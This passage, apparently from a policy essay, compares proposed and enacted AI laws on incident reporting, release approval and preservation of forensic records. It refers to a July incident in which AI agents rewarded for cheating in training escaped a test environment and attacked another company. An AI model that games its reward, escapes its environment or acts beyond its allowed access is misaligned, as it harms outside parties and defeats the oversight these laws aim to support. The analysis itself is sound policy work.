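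The MONITOR Act goes furthest in controlling releases. As Hashim and colleagues explain, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement doesn't depend on an incident, so a company could not avoid it by arguing about what counts as one. The regulator would still need to define which behaviour in tests justifies a refusal. A check at release also comes late. If approval were the only safeguard, a company could still run an unapproved model internally, with the consequences seen in July.

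The table sorts the texts by standard and by where they place the main duty. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and leaves out the MONITOR Act, whose main requirement does not depend on a failure.

| Text | Status, early December 2026 | What makes it a failure | Main duty | Would the Hugging Face break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Bill | Instruction, intention, control or harm | Testing and disclosure before release | Yes |
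| SB 53 | In force | Mostly harm | Safety framework, then reporting | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Mostly harm | Safety framework, then reporting | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | Harm for reports, control for risk assessment | Risk assessment, then reporting | Probably, if the rules reach the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Mostly intention and control | Ability to shut down, then reporting | Doubtful, because of the exception for tests |
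| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Control or harm | Safety framework, outside assessment, reporting | Probably |

None of the American texts in the table specifically requires a developer to check what its training rewards. The training tasks that rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report them under either state law.

### Can a law ignore the cause?

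Drafters can reasonably reply to complaints about the escape frame that a law can require a report of a failure without identifying its cause. A railway can be required to report every derailment, whether the rails, brakes or driver caused it. In the same way, a law can require a report whenever a model attacks another company, whatever made the model do it. Legislators don't need to understand reinforcement learning to write such a law, and its definition will still work if researchers change their minds about the causes.

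Defining a failure by its results is right for deciding when a company must report, because a company is unlikely to know the cause of a complicated failure within 72 hours. OpenAI announced its involvement in July and was still explaining the agents' behaviour in late August. If the law covered only failures caused by a badly chosen reward, a company could truthfully say for weeks that it did not know whether it had such a failure. A definition based on results also treats a gamed reward, a goal that generalised badly and a coding error alike, which is fair to the victim.

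The reply works less well once the report has arrived, because preventing another derailment requires knowing whether the rail or the brakes failed. Under SB 53, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could accurately write that its agents left a test environment and attacked another firm, but another laboratory could not tell from that whether to check its own network, prompts or graders.

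Other laboratories may see even less. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summary that begins in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals and similar information. The state will also review each year whether to update its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but that review does not have to cover "critical safety incident".

The sponsors of the kill switch bill want to know what causes failures. In their press release, they promise to preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures". Under the bill, Homeland Security could investigate and subpoena documents. A company that received an emergency order would have to keep the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while the model ran).

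Those records would let an investigator replay the failure, but not find out whether training had rewarded it. That requires the grader, the training tasks and some saved versions of the model. The bill does not require a company to keep any of them, so the company could delete them before an investigator issues a subpoena.

The escape frame could seriously weaken a law by narrowing what evidence is preserved. An official who thinks the model broke away from correct programming would naturally preserve the model and the record of its escape, but might overlook the training records that an official who suspects the training would also keep. Drafters could add "graders, training tasks and saved versions" to the list in one line, although storing them could be expensive for companies.

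S. 2938 is better on this point, despite clause (A). It would let the Secretary of Energy demand a model's training data, weights and code, and "detailed information regarding the training". An official could use these to discover that a model had done exactly what its training rewarded, and that clause (A) therefore did not apply. But the bill uses this information to assess models before release, and has no separate procedure for investigating an incident.

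Europe's code of practice comes closest to requiring an explanation. It says a company's report on a serious incident should include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. A company could follow this literally and trace the outputs back only as far as the prompt. But a reward that taught the model to cheat during training also contributed to its outputs, so a regulator would have good grounds to ask about it.

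Reporting a failure and explaining its cause can have different deadlines. A first notice, due within days, needs to cover only what the system did, to whom, and whether it has stopped. A second report, due perhaps three months later, could explain the cause, including anything training had rewarded. California and New York already let a developer amend its first report when it learns more, but neither state requires amendments.
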